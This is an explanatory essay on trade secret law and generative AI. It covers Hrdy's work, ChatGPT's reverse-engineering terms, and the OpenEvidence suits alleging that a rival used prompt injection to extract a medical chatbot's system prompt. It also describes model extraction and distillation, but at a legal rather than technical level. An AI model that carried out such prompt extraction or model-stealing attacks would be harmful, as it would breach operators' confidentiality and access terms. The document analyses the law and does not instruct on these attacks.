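# Camilla Hrdy on AI model secrecy, transparency and regulation

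## Which parts of an AI model can be a trade secret

Camilla Hrdy is a professor at Rutgers Law School who works on intellectual property, mainly trade secrets. Hrdy's *Resume* (2026) lists two 2025 articles that apply trade secret law to generative AI, *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* and *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*. They deal with the puzzle that a company such as OpenAI sells ChatGPT to almost anyone yet expects courts to treat much of what is inside it as secret.

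Whether courts will protect an AI model as a trade secret depends on which part is at issue. A company that sues over a trade secret must identify the specific information it claims, and that information must meet several requirements.

### The legal test

Two statutes define a trade secret in the United States, in very similar terms. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model law for the states. Hrdy (2023) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Independent Economic Value* that every state except New York has adopted some version of it.

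The United States Code (2021) defines trade secrets broadly, covering "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical" and similar information. A formula, a customer list or a log of failed experiments can qualify if it also meets the requirements that follow.

To be a trade secret, information must not be generally known to people who could profit from it. A training technique that appears in a published paper doesn't qualify, however carefully a company guards its own notes on it.

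The information also must not be readily ascertainable, which means easy to discover by lawful means. Information that a competitor could find without much trouble doesn't qualify, even if none has found it yet. Hrdy (2025) explains in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* that courts have let software companies claim secrecy in source code even after selling the program widely, because customers receive a compiled version that is difficult to turn back into readable code. The source code can stay secret as long as extracting it from the product takes real work.

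The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to protect the information. Hrdy writes in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) that courts are generous about this, giving weight to passwords, compiled code and terms of use that restrict what customers may do. But some courts have held that a company that releases software features without a confidentiality provision forfeits secrecy in those that any user can plainly see. Hrdy thinks a similar problem arises when a user can get information out of an AI model by simple prompting, with little time or cost.

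The last requirement is that the information have economic value because it is secret. A claim can fail on this requirement alone, and Hrdy has written more about it than about the others.

A valid trade secret gives its owner only a limited right. The owner can sue for misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret in a way the law forbids, such as by theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence. A competitor does nothing wrong by arriving at the same information independently, or by buying the product and studying it to work out how it functions, which is known as reverse engineering.

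### Why developers choose secrecy over patents

Patents are the usual alternative for a company with a new technology. Hrdy and Lemley (2021), in *Abandoning Trade Secrets*, describe patents as a bargain. The inventor must disclose the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, and the patent ends twenty years after the application. In return, the owner can stop everyone else from using the invention, including people who came up with it on their own. A trade secret needs no registration or disclosure and has no fixed term. Coca-Cola, for example, has kept its formula secret since the nineteenth century. But protection ends when the secret gets out, and it doesn't stop others from using what they honestly discover on their own.

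Hrdy thinks the usual factors favor secrecy over patents for at least some aspects of AI. The primary reason in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* is "the sheer ease of maintaining secrecy". Users of a chatbot, for example, receive its answers over the internet and never hold the program itself. Protection may also last longer, and the company avoids publication, which in the patent system can come within 18 months of filing. Patents can also be hard to get. The Patent Office may reject an AI invention as an abstract idea, as obvious, or as insufficiently described, and a patent needs a human inventor, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022. Trade secret law doesn't require a human inventor, so it can cover material that an AI system generated by itself, a point Hrdy develops in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*.

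Hrdy credits another reason to Ken Corsello. If an algorithm is hard enough to discover that it qualifies as a trade secret, a company that patented it would have great difficulty telling whether a rival was using it, and a patent is worth little to an owner who cannot detect infringement.

*Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* also describes the models as "highly vulnerable" to reverse engineering, which is in slight tension with the first of these reasons. Secrecy is less valuable than it seems if a rival may lawfully undo it, so developers try to forbid reverse engineering by contract.

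### The parts of a model

In the *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* post, Hrdy names algorithms, code, training data and aspects of a model's architecture as the main things a generative AI company might protect. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* adds model weights and system prompts. Outsiders have a different interest in these items, because they want to judge the system. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, says that trade secrecy "throttles flows of information" about a technology's reliability, safety and discriminatory effects, and that without this information nobody can tell what the technology is worth.

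Algorithms are the procedures a developer uses to train the model and the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Someone who wants to know why a hiring tool ranks one applicant above another would want to see them, although they explain only part of a modern model's behavior. Code is those procedures written as a working program. Even if a company describes its method honestly, the program may contain a mistake, and someone who can read the code can check it against the description.

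Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model would want to know which patients the data covers, since a model that learned mostly from one group may do worse on others. Knowing what is in the data also helps in judging test scores, because a high score proves little if the model was trained on the test questions. California has passed a disclosure law covering training data.

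Architecture means the overall design of the system, including its components and how they connect. Hrdy also includes how the developer trained, implemented and fine-tuned the model (fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose). An outsider could learn from this, for example, whether a safeguard was trained into the model or is a separate filter that an operator could switch off.

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A researcher who has the weights can run the model privately, repeat tests on a version that does not change, and examine its internal workings. Access through a chat window allows very little of this. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove safeguards, so a developer can have safety as well as commercial reasons for withholding the weights.

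System prompts are the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives along with the user's question. If an assistant keeps recommending one company's products, the system prompt may show whether it was instructed to. Hrdy groups system prompts with fine-tuning information, but engineers usually treat them separately, and the difference matters for secrecy. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which users never see, whereas a system prompt is text in the model's input, and users have often gotten models to repeat it. System prompts are probably the hardest item on the list to keep secret, and they are at the center of lawsuits by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors.

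Hrdy is cautious about whether weights and system prompts can be trade secrets. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* answers "Potentially" for each. Practicing lawyers sound more confident. David Almeling, who chairs the trade secret group at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, told Law360 that any part of an AI system can qualify if it meets the definition. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* goes further, citing Hrdy to support its finding that the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the definition.

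The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because everyone agrees that the legal elements of a trade secret decide the matter. In lawsuits, plaintiffs often fail before the court considers those elements. Baake finds in *The Goldilocks Problem* that AI companies with valuable, secret programs have lost because they described those programs at the wrong level of detail. The description has to be plain enough for a layperson and precise enough to separate the secret from what specialists already know.

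### Open and closed models

Hrdy's evidence that companies regard weights as trade secrets is indirect and comes from what they release when they call a model open. The public can use a closed-source model, but its developer withholds the code, weights and training data. Hrdy pointed out in October 2025 that OpenAI had released the weights of a model it marketed as "open source" but not those of its other ChatGPT models. Meta had released some weights for its Llama models. If publishing the weights is a large part of what makes a model open, then the weights are a large part of what a company withholds when it keeps a model closed.

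This is good evidence of how companies behave, but it doesn't establish that a court would agree with them, since a company can withhold information that doesn't meet the legal test for a trade secret.

Once anyone can download a model's weights, the weights are generally known and their owner cannot make them a trade secret again. The developer can still keep the model's other parts secret, including its training data, so a person who wants to check an "open" model for bias may lack the information they most need.

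### Value that comes from secrecy

Hrdy (2022), in *The Value in Secrecy*, argues that secrecy alone does not make information a trade secret. The statutes require that the information derive "independent economic value, actual or potential" from the fact that others do not know it and cannot easily find it out. Hrdy's encyclopedia entry points to similar wording in the European Union's directive and in TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property. Both require that the information have commercial value because it is secret.

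Hrdy disagrees with the many lawyers who have treated this requirement as a formality. They assume that information must be valuable if companies guard it and go to court over it, and Julia Haines, reviewing Hrdy's article for Jotwell (2021), finds the same assumption in the influential economic work of William Landes and Richard Posner. But a company's best-kept secret may be worthless when compared with what the rest of the industry knows. Companies also sue for reasons unrelated to the information's value, and Haines mentions the harassment of former employees and small firms that cannot afford a defense. Even valuable information fails the requirement if its value comes from something other than secrecy.

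Haines illustrates the last point with a hypothetical password that a company shows to nobody outside and changes every month. The password is not generally known, no outsider can readily discover it, and the precautions are sensible. But it is not a trade secret, because knowing it would not help a competitor make or sell anything better. Any harm from a leak would come from access to the files behind the password, which may or may not be trade secrets themselves. A recipe for a secret sauce does qualify, because the sauce gives its maker an edge for as long as rivals cannot copy it.

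Hrdy identifies four ways a claim can lack the necessary value. The password fails on causation. A claim can also fail on amount (the value is trivial), type (the value is not commercial) or timing (the value has passed or is only a distant hope).

Hrdy's earlier article with Mark Lemley of Stanford dealt with when information stops being a trade secret. Hrdy and Lemley argue that if Coca-Cola stopped making or licensing soft drinks, its formula would cease to be a trade secret even if nobody ever published it, and that the source code of the first version of Microsoft Word must also lose protection at some point. By that reasoning, the weights of a long-retired AI model could lose protection too. The developer could argue against this, though, if the old weights still revealed methods used in its current products. Hrdy and Lemley note a Michigan decision in which a federal court observed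 that a new iPhone does not make the secrets of the previous one worthless.

Hrdy and Lemley found in 2021 that judges routinely let plaintiffs meet the requirement with weak inferences from facts such as how much they had spent on development. Large AI models cost so much to train that their developers would almost always meet it this way. A year later, Hrdy saw some federal courts becoming stricter and urged the rest to follow.

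Other scholars doubt that the independent economic value requirement works in its present form. In *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, Dickinson criticizes courts for overlooking competition when they accept development costs as proof of value and when they dismiss whole categories of information as the wrong type. The second criticism seems to apply to part of Hrdy's own scheme. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) are more pessimistic. They count independent economic value among the legal screens that fail to separate secrets with social value from those that only benefit their owners, and they consider whether making protection costly to claim would work better.

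The requirement is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the main parts of an AI model. Keeping the weights secret is clearly valuable, because a rival with a copy could offer the same model without paying to train it. System prompts are a less certain case, and Hrdy has asked whether a prompt affects a model's performance enough to give its owner any advantage.

A company's internal record of failed safety tests would be even harder to classify. Hrdy's reasoning implies that if secrecy only spares the company embarrassment, the record is confidential but not a trade secret. But Hrdy and Lemley accept that knowledge of what does not work can be valuable because it saves a competitor from repeating the same mistakes, so a record with enough engineering detail might qualify.

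## ChatGPT's terms of use and the right to study a product

Hrdy argues in *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2025) that developers use trade secret law and contracts together to stop the public from learning how their models work. She also argues that federal law limits what those contracts can achieve.

### How a product on sale stays secret

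Selling a product doesn't necessarily reveal how the seller made it. In *Trade Secret Law's On-Sale Bar*, Hrdy gives the example of a soft drink with a secret formula. The company can sell the drink everywhere and still sue an employee who takes the formula to a competitor.

Software companies rely on the same principle when they sell compiled programs and keep the source code secret. A ChatGPT user doesn't receive even a compiled program, because the model runs on OpenAI's computers. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) write in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that sending requests to such a service shows what it does, but not how.

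A competitor can learn a great deal from a model's outputs without seeing its weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe how an outsider can submit many prompts to a closed model, record the responses and train another model on them. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca this way, by training Meta's Llama on answers from ChatGPT, without access to ChatGPT's weights. Alpaca's output resembled ChatGPT's, although the model was far smaller.

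Passwords and remote servers therefore protect some parts of a model better than others, and developers use contracts to cover the rest. Hrdy thinks software companies did the same before them. In an October 2024 talk, summarized by the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, she denied that generative AI has put trade secret law "in crisis". She said the rules courts made for software apply fairly straightforwardly to generative AI, but bring the same problem, "a classic overprotection story" in which companies can keep treating technology as a trade secret "long after factual secrecy has ended".

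Factual secrecy means that outsiders don't know the information and would struggle to find it. Legal secrecy means that a court will act against someone who takes it. Hrdy uses "overprotection" to mean that information remains legally secret after it has stopped being factually secret.

### What OpenAI forbids

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes Hrdy as writing that every ChatGPT user is subject to a clause that "prohibits a wide variety of methods of reverse engineering ChatGPT's secrets". The clause is still in force. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on January 1, bar users from trying to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover the source code or underlying components" of the service, including its models and algorithms, or helping anyone else to do so.

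Another clause forbids users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Hrdy regards this as a noncompete provision, like the clauses that stop employees from joining a rival. The restriction is odd because the same terms make the user the owner of the output. Other clauses prohibit extracting data or output automatically and bypassing protective measures. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover companies and developers, also explicitly prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks".

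The ban on reverse engineering isn't limited to copying or commercial use, and it has no exception for research. Read literally, it covers a journalist who tries to find out whether ChatGPT has hidden instructions about an election.

The clause does not apply where "applicable law" prohibits the restriction. This exception matters more in Europe than in the US. A European directive on computer programs voids some contract terms that stop a lawful user from studying how a program works, while US law has no equivalent general rule. It is unclear, though, how the directive applies to someone who uses a program over the internet and never has a copy.

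Users have little say in these terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026) observe in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few people read such terms and fewer understand their legal effect. Companies have good reason to add more of them, because a clause that restrains users can also help a company prove that it has a trade secret. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise firms to prohibit scraping, reverse engineering and prompt injection (feeding a model instructions designed to override its own), and to keep records of incidents as evidence of "reasonable measures" in later lawsuits.

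### How a broken promise becomes misappropriation

Someone who breaks OpenAI's terms has at least breached a contract. To win a trade secret case as well, the company must show that the user learned a trade secret by improper means. The DTSA's examples of improper means don't include breaking a website's terms, so the company has to show that it qualifies.

OpenAI could argue that its terms create a duty to maintain secrecy, since breaching such a duty is one of trade secret law's examples of improper means. Hrdy doubts that a standard contract that millions of people accept without negotiating can create this duty. She was discussing OpenEvidence, whose terms at least describe its software as confidential. The argument looks even weaker for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's consumer terms don't require users to keep what they learn confidential.

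The company could instead argue that knowingly violating the terms is itself improper. This is the argument that worries Hrdy. She reports that courts have accepted it in some trade secret cases, but she treats the question as open for AI models.

A California dispute over DVDs shows that the argument could extend to people who never accepted the terms. After a program for unscrambling DVDs appeared on the internet in 1999, the film industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner, who had reposted the code. It alleged that the program's creator had reverse engineered a DVD player in breach of a click-through license, which Bunner himself had never accepted. When the case reached the California Supreme Court in 2003, Justice Carlos Moreno wrote in a separate opinion that no court had let a company use a consumer form contract to change the statutory definition of improper means, especially against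 someone who wasn't a party to the contract. Moreno's opinion isn't binding, and the case ended on another ground. An appeals court lifted the order against Bunner because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret.

Bunner's position shows why it matters whether breaking the terms counts as improper means. A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it, but misappropriation also covers anyone who acquires, uses or discloses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who used improper means. A newspaper or a rival developer could therefore be liable for information that another person obtained by breaking the terms.

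Remedies under the DTSA are also harsher than those for breach of contract. For breach of contract, a court usually awards the loss that the breach caused, which may be small or hard to prove. Under the DTSA, a court can also order the defendant to give up profits from the secret. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the original damages and make the defendant pay the owner's legal fees.

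### The preemption argument

Hrdy's solution relies on the DTSA's definition of improper means, which "does not include reverse engineering" (18 U.S.C. § 1839(6)). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) draws the usual conclusion that a person who lawfully buys a product and takes it apart generally doesn't violate the act.

For claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act itself, Hrdy bases her argument on the statute's text. Congress excluded reverse engineering from the definition of "improper means" and made no exception for people who had promised not to do it. In her view, a company shouldn't be able to add that exception through its standard terms.

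The company could also sue under a state's trade secret law. Against such a claim, Hrdy relies on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law's summary of the article, a state law that treats lawful reverse engineering as misappropriation conflicts with the DTSA, so the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution displaces it. Under this argument, reverse engineering a publicly distributed AI model could not be misappropriation under either law, even if the terms of use prohibit it.

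The federal rule may be unnecessary in California, where the trade secret statute provides that reverse engineering "alone" is not improper means. OpenAI's terms choose California law. But a company could argue that reverse engineering combined with a breach of contract is not reverse engineering "alone." Hrdy's rule would prevent that argument, and it would also apply in states with less explicit statutes.

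Parties can still dispute what counts as reverse engineering under the rule. Traditionally, a buyer takes apart a product they own, whereas a chatbot user has only an account. Troutman Pepper Locke warns that using targeted prompts to recreate a trade secret may be misappropriation. If courts treat questioning a chatbot as closer to hacking than to taking apart a purchased machine, the exclusion for reverse engineering won't help the user.

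### The clause that preserves state remedies

The most serious legal objection to Hrdy's proposal comes from the DTSA. Section 1838 provides, with an exception for whistleblowers, that the act shall not be read to "preempt or displace any other remedies" for the misappropriation of a trade secret. Congress added a federal claim and deliberately left the existing state claims in place. A company could argue that this rules out Hrdy's proposal, which would use the act to defeat a state remedy.

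One reply is that § 1838 preserves remedies for misappropriation but does not let states define misappropriation however they like. A state could offer higher damages or a longer deadline for suing, but it could not prohibit conduct that Congress had chosen to leave lawful. This reading fits Hrdy's reasoning and gives the federal exclusion some force in state cases.

But the reply works only if "misappropriation" in § 1838 has its federal meaning. States had their own definitions long before 2016, and a judge could reasonably think that Congress meant to preserve state laws as they stood, including those definitions. The Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that a clause preserving state lawsuits doesn't rule out preemption when state and federal law actually conflict. That helps Hrdy's argument somewhat, although § 1838 is more direct than the clause in *Geier* because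 it mentions preemption explicitly.

Patent law offers a way around the problem. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida statute that barred people from copying unpatented boat hulls by making a mold from an existing hull. The Court said the statute prohibited a form of reverse engineering of a product in the public domain and so interfered with the balance Congress had struck in patent law. Section 1838 limits only what courts may infer from the DTSA and its companion provisions, so it doesn't affect this argument. A court would still have to decide whether a rule that binds only users who agree to it resembles Florida's statute, which bound everyone.

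On balance, Hrdy's reading is strong in a case under the DTSA and more open to challenge in a case under state law.

### Whether the terms bind at all

Even if courts adopt Hrdy's rule, the company can still sue for breach of contract. In *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, an earlier article on employment, Hrdy and Seaman explain that contract claims can cover information that isn't a trade secret, because the parties' agreement determines what is covered. Hrdy accepts that mass-market terms may be enforceable as contracts. Her proposal would only stop a company from treating a breach of those terms as trade secret theft.

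Some courts have enforced such promises. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a license that came in the software's packaging banned reverse engineering. A federal appeals court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that federal copyright law overrode it.

Henderson and Lemley are more skeptical of the contracts themselves. A copyright license normally permits something the law would otherwise forbid, and a user who exceeds it can face a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely doesn't cover model weights or outputs, so there may be nothing to license. The company would then have only the user's promise to enforce, and copyright law may preempt that promise if it works like a private copyright. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had broken the site's terms by copying song transcriptions.

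Their argument seems stronger against the ban on building competing models than against the ban on reverse engineering. The ban on competing models controls what people do with text that OpenAI doesn't own, which is close to what copyright does, whereas the ban on reverse engineering restricts how people study a service, and *Bowers* is a precedent for enforcing it. Henderson and Lemley themselves expect anticompetitive clauses to be harder to enforce in court than clauses against harmful uses. In 2024, they also found that developers had enforced their terms by suspending accounts and had not sued for money.

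Hrdy's proposal would limit the damages and protect outsiders while leaving the contract claim in place. Henderson and Lemley's proposal would in some cases remove that claim as well, but it depends on copyright doctrine that courts apply inconsistently.

### An illustration

In a hypothetical case, a university researcher opens an ordinary account with a public chatbot whose terms match OpenAI's. Over three weeks, the researcher uses a script to send it several thousand questions. From the answers, the researcher infers that the system prompt includes instructions to avoid certain subjects and that a separate filter blocks some replies. The researcher publishes these findings, and a rival developer uses them to design its own filter.

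The researcher has probably broken the terms in at least two ways, by looking for underlying components and by collecting output automatically. The consequences depend on whether a court can treat those breaches as improper means.

| | If breaking the terms can be improper means | Under Hrdy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contract claim against the researcher | Possible | Still possible |
| Trade secret claim against the researcher | Possible, if the company proves the findings were secret and valuable | Fails, if the researcher only studied the product |
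| Money at stake | The company's losses, the researcher's gains, and perhaps extra damages and legal fees | The loss that the breach caused |
| The rival that used the findings | Liable if it knew or should have known about the breach | Not liable for misappropriation, and never agreed to the terms |
| The researcher's account | The company can close it | The company can close it |

For the researcher, the greatest difference is probably the size of the risk. A university's lawyers may accept the risk of a contract claim in which the company would struggle to prove any loss. They are less likely to accept the risk of a claim for multiplied damages that could also extend to the journal. The rival benefits even more, since it would not be liable under either theory.

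Hrdy's rule wouldn't protect a researcher who lied to get access, because misrepresentation is itself an improper means. It also wouldn't decide a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hrdy notes that the Supreme Court has indicated that breaking a contract doesn't necessarily violate that law. The company could also close the researcher's account, which might be enough to end the research.

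The rule also protects people who don't intend to inform the public. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* quotes official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act that allows someone who reverse engineers a product at great length and expense to claim the result as their own trade secret. A competitor would often prefer to do that, and the public learns something only when the person who studied the model publishes.

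### When a product on sale stops being secret

In newer work, Hrdy asks whether there is still a secret to misappropriate. Under patent law's on-sale bar, an inventor who has had an invention on sale for more than a year can no longer patent it. *Trade Secret Law's On-Sale Bar*, forthcoming in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that trade secret law has a similar bar in its requirement that a trade secret not be readily ascertainable, though lawyers commonly assume it has none. Hrdy calls this the "readily-ascertainable bar" and is also writing about it for a Missouri Law Review symposium on the DTSA's tenth anniversary, under the title *The Readily-Ascertainable Bar: Then and Now*.

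Hrdy proposes that once a company distributes a product to the public, courts should presume that any secrets in it have become readily ascertainable. The company could rebut the presumption by proving that reverse engineering the secrets would be costly or slow. Hrdy estimates from court decisions and the drafting history of the uniform act that "readily" can mean up to a few months. Courts should also consider how long the product has been on sale. If it has been available for fifty years and someone could extract the secret in three months, the information has probably entered the public domain.

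This would go further than the preemption proposal, which protects a person who actually reverse engineers a product. If the information was readily ascertainable, it isn't a trade secret, so the company cannot bring a trade secret claim even against an employee who took it. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law (2025) reports that Hrdy illustrated the issue with *Insulet v. EOFlow*, a 2024 case about a wearable insulin pump. A federal appeals court allowed evidence about reverse engineering to challenge whether features of the pump were secret.

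In the invented example, the company would have to explain why findings that took one researcher three weeks were hard to obtain. It would probably fail, although it could still sue for breach of contract. But the company could point out that ordinary questioning reveals very little about its weights and training data, so the presumption would do it little harm there.

Contracts could weaken this proposal as well. The statutory test is whether others can readily find the information by proper means, and a company could argue that its terms leave users with no proper means of finding it. Hrdy acknowledged in 2025 that contractual precautions would help companies show that their secrets were not readily ascertainable. The two proposals therefore depend on each other. If reverse engineering remains a proper means despite the terms, a company cannot use those terms to show that easily discovered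 information is not readily ascertainable.

AI is also making reverse engineering easier, which challenges the precedent of compiled code. Mandel and colleagues report that on SRE-Bench, a test of figuring out how unfamiliar compiled programs work, GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the problems. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program. Enthusiasts took nearly two years to turn the game *Ocarina of Time* back into source code. In 2026, one developer running many AI agents did almost the same for a *Call of Duty* game in about three months.

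Three months is within Hrdy's estimate of what "readily" can mean, although the *Call of Duty* project used hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and must have been expensive. Mandel and colleagues conclude that AI is "precipitating a crisis in IP law", because the law tolerated reverse engineering on the assumption that it would stay difficult. When Hrdy denied there was a crisis, she was discussing whether the old rules could handle AI products. Those rules may well still apply, but they will protect less if courts take seriously the requirement that a trade secret not be readily ascertainable.

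The case law on generative AI and trade secrets is still at an early stage. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) discusses two recent federal decisions on the risks of sharing confidential information with an AI platform, and expects courts to develop the law over a long period. In one, *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the court dismissed a user's DTSA claims because the user had voluntarily disclosed the alleged secrets to OpenAI while working with ChatGPT.

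## The OpenEvidence lawsuits and the questioning of AI models

On February 26, 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, for getting OpenEvidence's AI model to reveal its own instructions. Hrdy expected the case to test whether drawing information out of a model is lawful reverse engineering or misappropriation. OpenEvidence later sued two more companies, and all three cases ended without resolving that question.

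### The complaint

OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers medical questions on topics such as diagnoses and side effects. Members of the public could ask it two questions a week for free. Licensed medical professionals could ask unlimited questions after supplying a license number and accepting terms of use that required them to attest to their status.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence mainly accuses Pathway of posing as a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get unlimited access, then making dozens of prompt injection attempts to get the model to disclose how it worked. The main secret at stake was the system prompt, which OpenEvidence called its "crown jewel".

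OpenEvidence sued in federal court in Massachusetts, alleging misappropriation under the DTSA, breach of its terms of use, and unauthorized access to a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It also brought a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material.

### How the lawsuits ended

In June 2025, OpenEvidence filed similar suits against Veracity Health and Doximity, which runs an online platform for doctors. Doximity then bought Pathway. In October, OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway case but kept the right to sue again, and said it would pursue the same allegations in the Doximity suit (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). About a week later, it told a California court that it had settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack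 Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

The Doximity case lasted another year. Doximity accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. The law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt Injection, Model Extraction* says the defense also argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a trade secret in its system prompt. OpenEvidence later amended its complaint and, by Steptoe's account, dropped the trade secret and copyright claims but kept the contract claim.

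The court ruled on the amended complaint on January 22, 2026. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Doximity's accounts, the judge dismissed OpenEvidence's claim for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property) and two of Pathway's counterclaims. The other claims could go ahead, including Doximity's counterclaims against OpenEvidence. Hughes (2026) reported on October 20, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, that the companies had since settled.

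OpenEvidence may have dropped the claim for tactical reasons, so the decision doesn't show that the claim would have failed. But with a contract claim, OpenEvidence did not have to prove that its prompt was secret and valuable, which Hrdy had expected to be difficult.

### Hrdy's analysis of the trade secret claim

Soon after OpenEvidence filed the first suit, Hrdy predicted that its trade secret claim would at first look "very strong" to the court. Early in a lawsuit, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and OpenEvidence alleged impersonation and something close to hacking. Later the company would have needed evidence, and Hrdy had questions about several parts of the claim.

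Hrdy asked how hard it is to discover a system prompt and how many well-chosen questions it takes. The complaint could have hurt OpenEvidence on this point, because if a few dozen typed messages were enough, the prompt was much easier to get than source code inside a compiled program. Even an ordinary user limited to two questions a week could have asked two dozen in about three months, which is within her later estimate of what "readily" can mean. This assumes that the public version ran on the same prompt and that the user would have asked the right questions.

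Hrdy's doubt about the prompt's economic value would also have mattered, since a competitor with a different model might gain little from it. OpenEvidence would probably have done best to argue that its instructions reflected costly work on how to handle medical questions, but it would have had to show that this work gave it an advantage.

Hrdy asked whether OpenEvidence could meet the reasonable measures requirement after releasing the model to the whole medical profession and the general public. Going by the software cases, release alone probably wouldn't defeat the claim. OpenEvidence also checked license numbers and had terms of use, but those precautions controlled who could use the model and did less to stop it from revealing its prompt to users who had access.

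OpenEvidence suggested that its terms put Pathway under a duty of confidentiality, but Hrdy thought courts were unlikely to find one in mass-market terms. Such a duty usually comes from a relationship of trust, like the one between a company and an employee who learns its secrets at work, and Hrdy called the Pathway dispute "not an 'insider' case".

Without a duty of confidentiality, OpenEvidence had to show that Pathway used improper means. Hrdy pointed to three allegations that could support this: Pathway used someone else's medical identification, used a technique often described as hacking, and broke terms that prohibited reverse engineering and automated access.

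The impersonation was probably the strongest of these, because the DTSA lists misrepresentation as an example of improper means. The other two depend on how judges view questioning a chatbot. Hrdy asked whether they would compare it to buying a product and taking it apart, or to flying over an unfinished factory to see inside. The second comparison comes from *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), in which a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built chemical plant from the air was improper, even though the photographers broke no other law.

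The same issue affects whether the prompt was secret. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, suggests that whatever a model reveals to a curious user with legitimate credentials could well be readily ascertainable. But if a court held that prompt injection was improper, the prompt could remain a trade secret even though it was easy to extract.

### Compulife and the use of bots

Hrdy cited *Compulife v. Newman* to suggest that courts might regard prompt injection as inherently improper. Compulife ran a website that gave free life insurance quotes from its database. Competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, a job that would have taken people thousands of hours.

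No single quote was a trade secret, because anyone could request one. In 2020, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court held that taking so many could still misappropriate the underlying database. It reasoned that Compulife had let the public take as many quotes as people could gather by hand, but "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The court compared the bot to aerial photography and sent the case back for another trial. In 2024, it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated the database.

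*Compulife* fits the allegations against Pathway only loosely. The court was concerned with scale, and said that collecting quotes by hand was "unlikely ever to constitute improper means". A person can easily type a few dozen messages. OpenEvidence objected to what the messages were designed to do, and *Compulife* is less relevant to that. The decision is more useful to a company whose competitor has collected millions of answers.

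### Distillation and the accusation against DeepSeek

Developers collect answers on that scale for distillation, which means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"). Stanford's Alpaca, for example, was trained this way. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the legal dispute is about distilling someone else's model.

Hrdy distinguishes distillation from a model extraction attack, a more aggressive attempt to replicate a model's entire functionality by systematically questioning it. She admits that the difference is subtle and that some sources treat distillation as a form of model stealing. When she asked a panel at a 2023 trade secret conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, several panelists laughed. Devin Owens, a law student with a computer science background, persuaded her that it was possible.

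In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to build a competing model from ChatGPT. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, Hrdy writes that distillation seems to violate OpenAI's terms of use, so a contract claim is plausible, but that trade secret law "may or may not condone this conduct". Trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering, but courts in software cases have treated data scraping as improper means, especially when terms of use prohibited it.

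DeepSeek's developers say they built their model independently, which would be a complete defense if true. Hrdy treated the accusation as unproven. In its summary of her February 2025 talk at Temple University, Rutgers described the use of stolen secrets as only "one hypothesis".

Hrdy's prediction about the courts differs from the rule she would prefer. If federal law protects reverse engineering even when terms of use forbid it, as she proposes, then breaking OpenAI's terms wouldn't make distillation misappropriation. The developer would still need to have gained access honestly, and a court would have to agree that distillation is a kind of reverse engineering.

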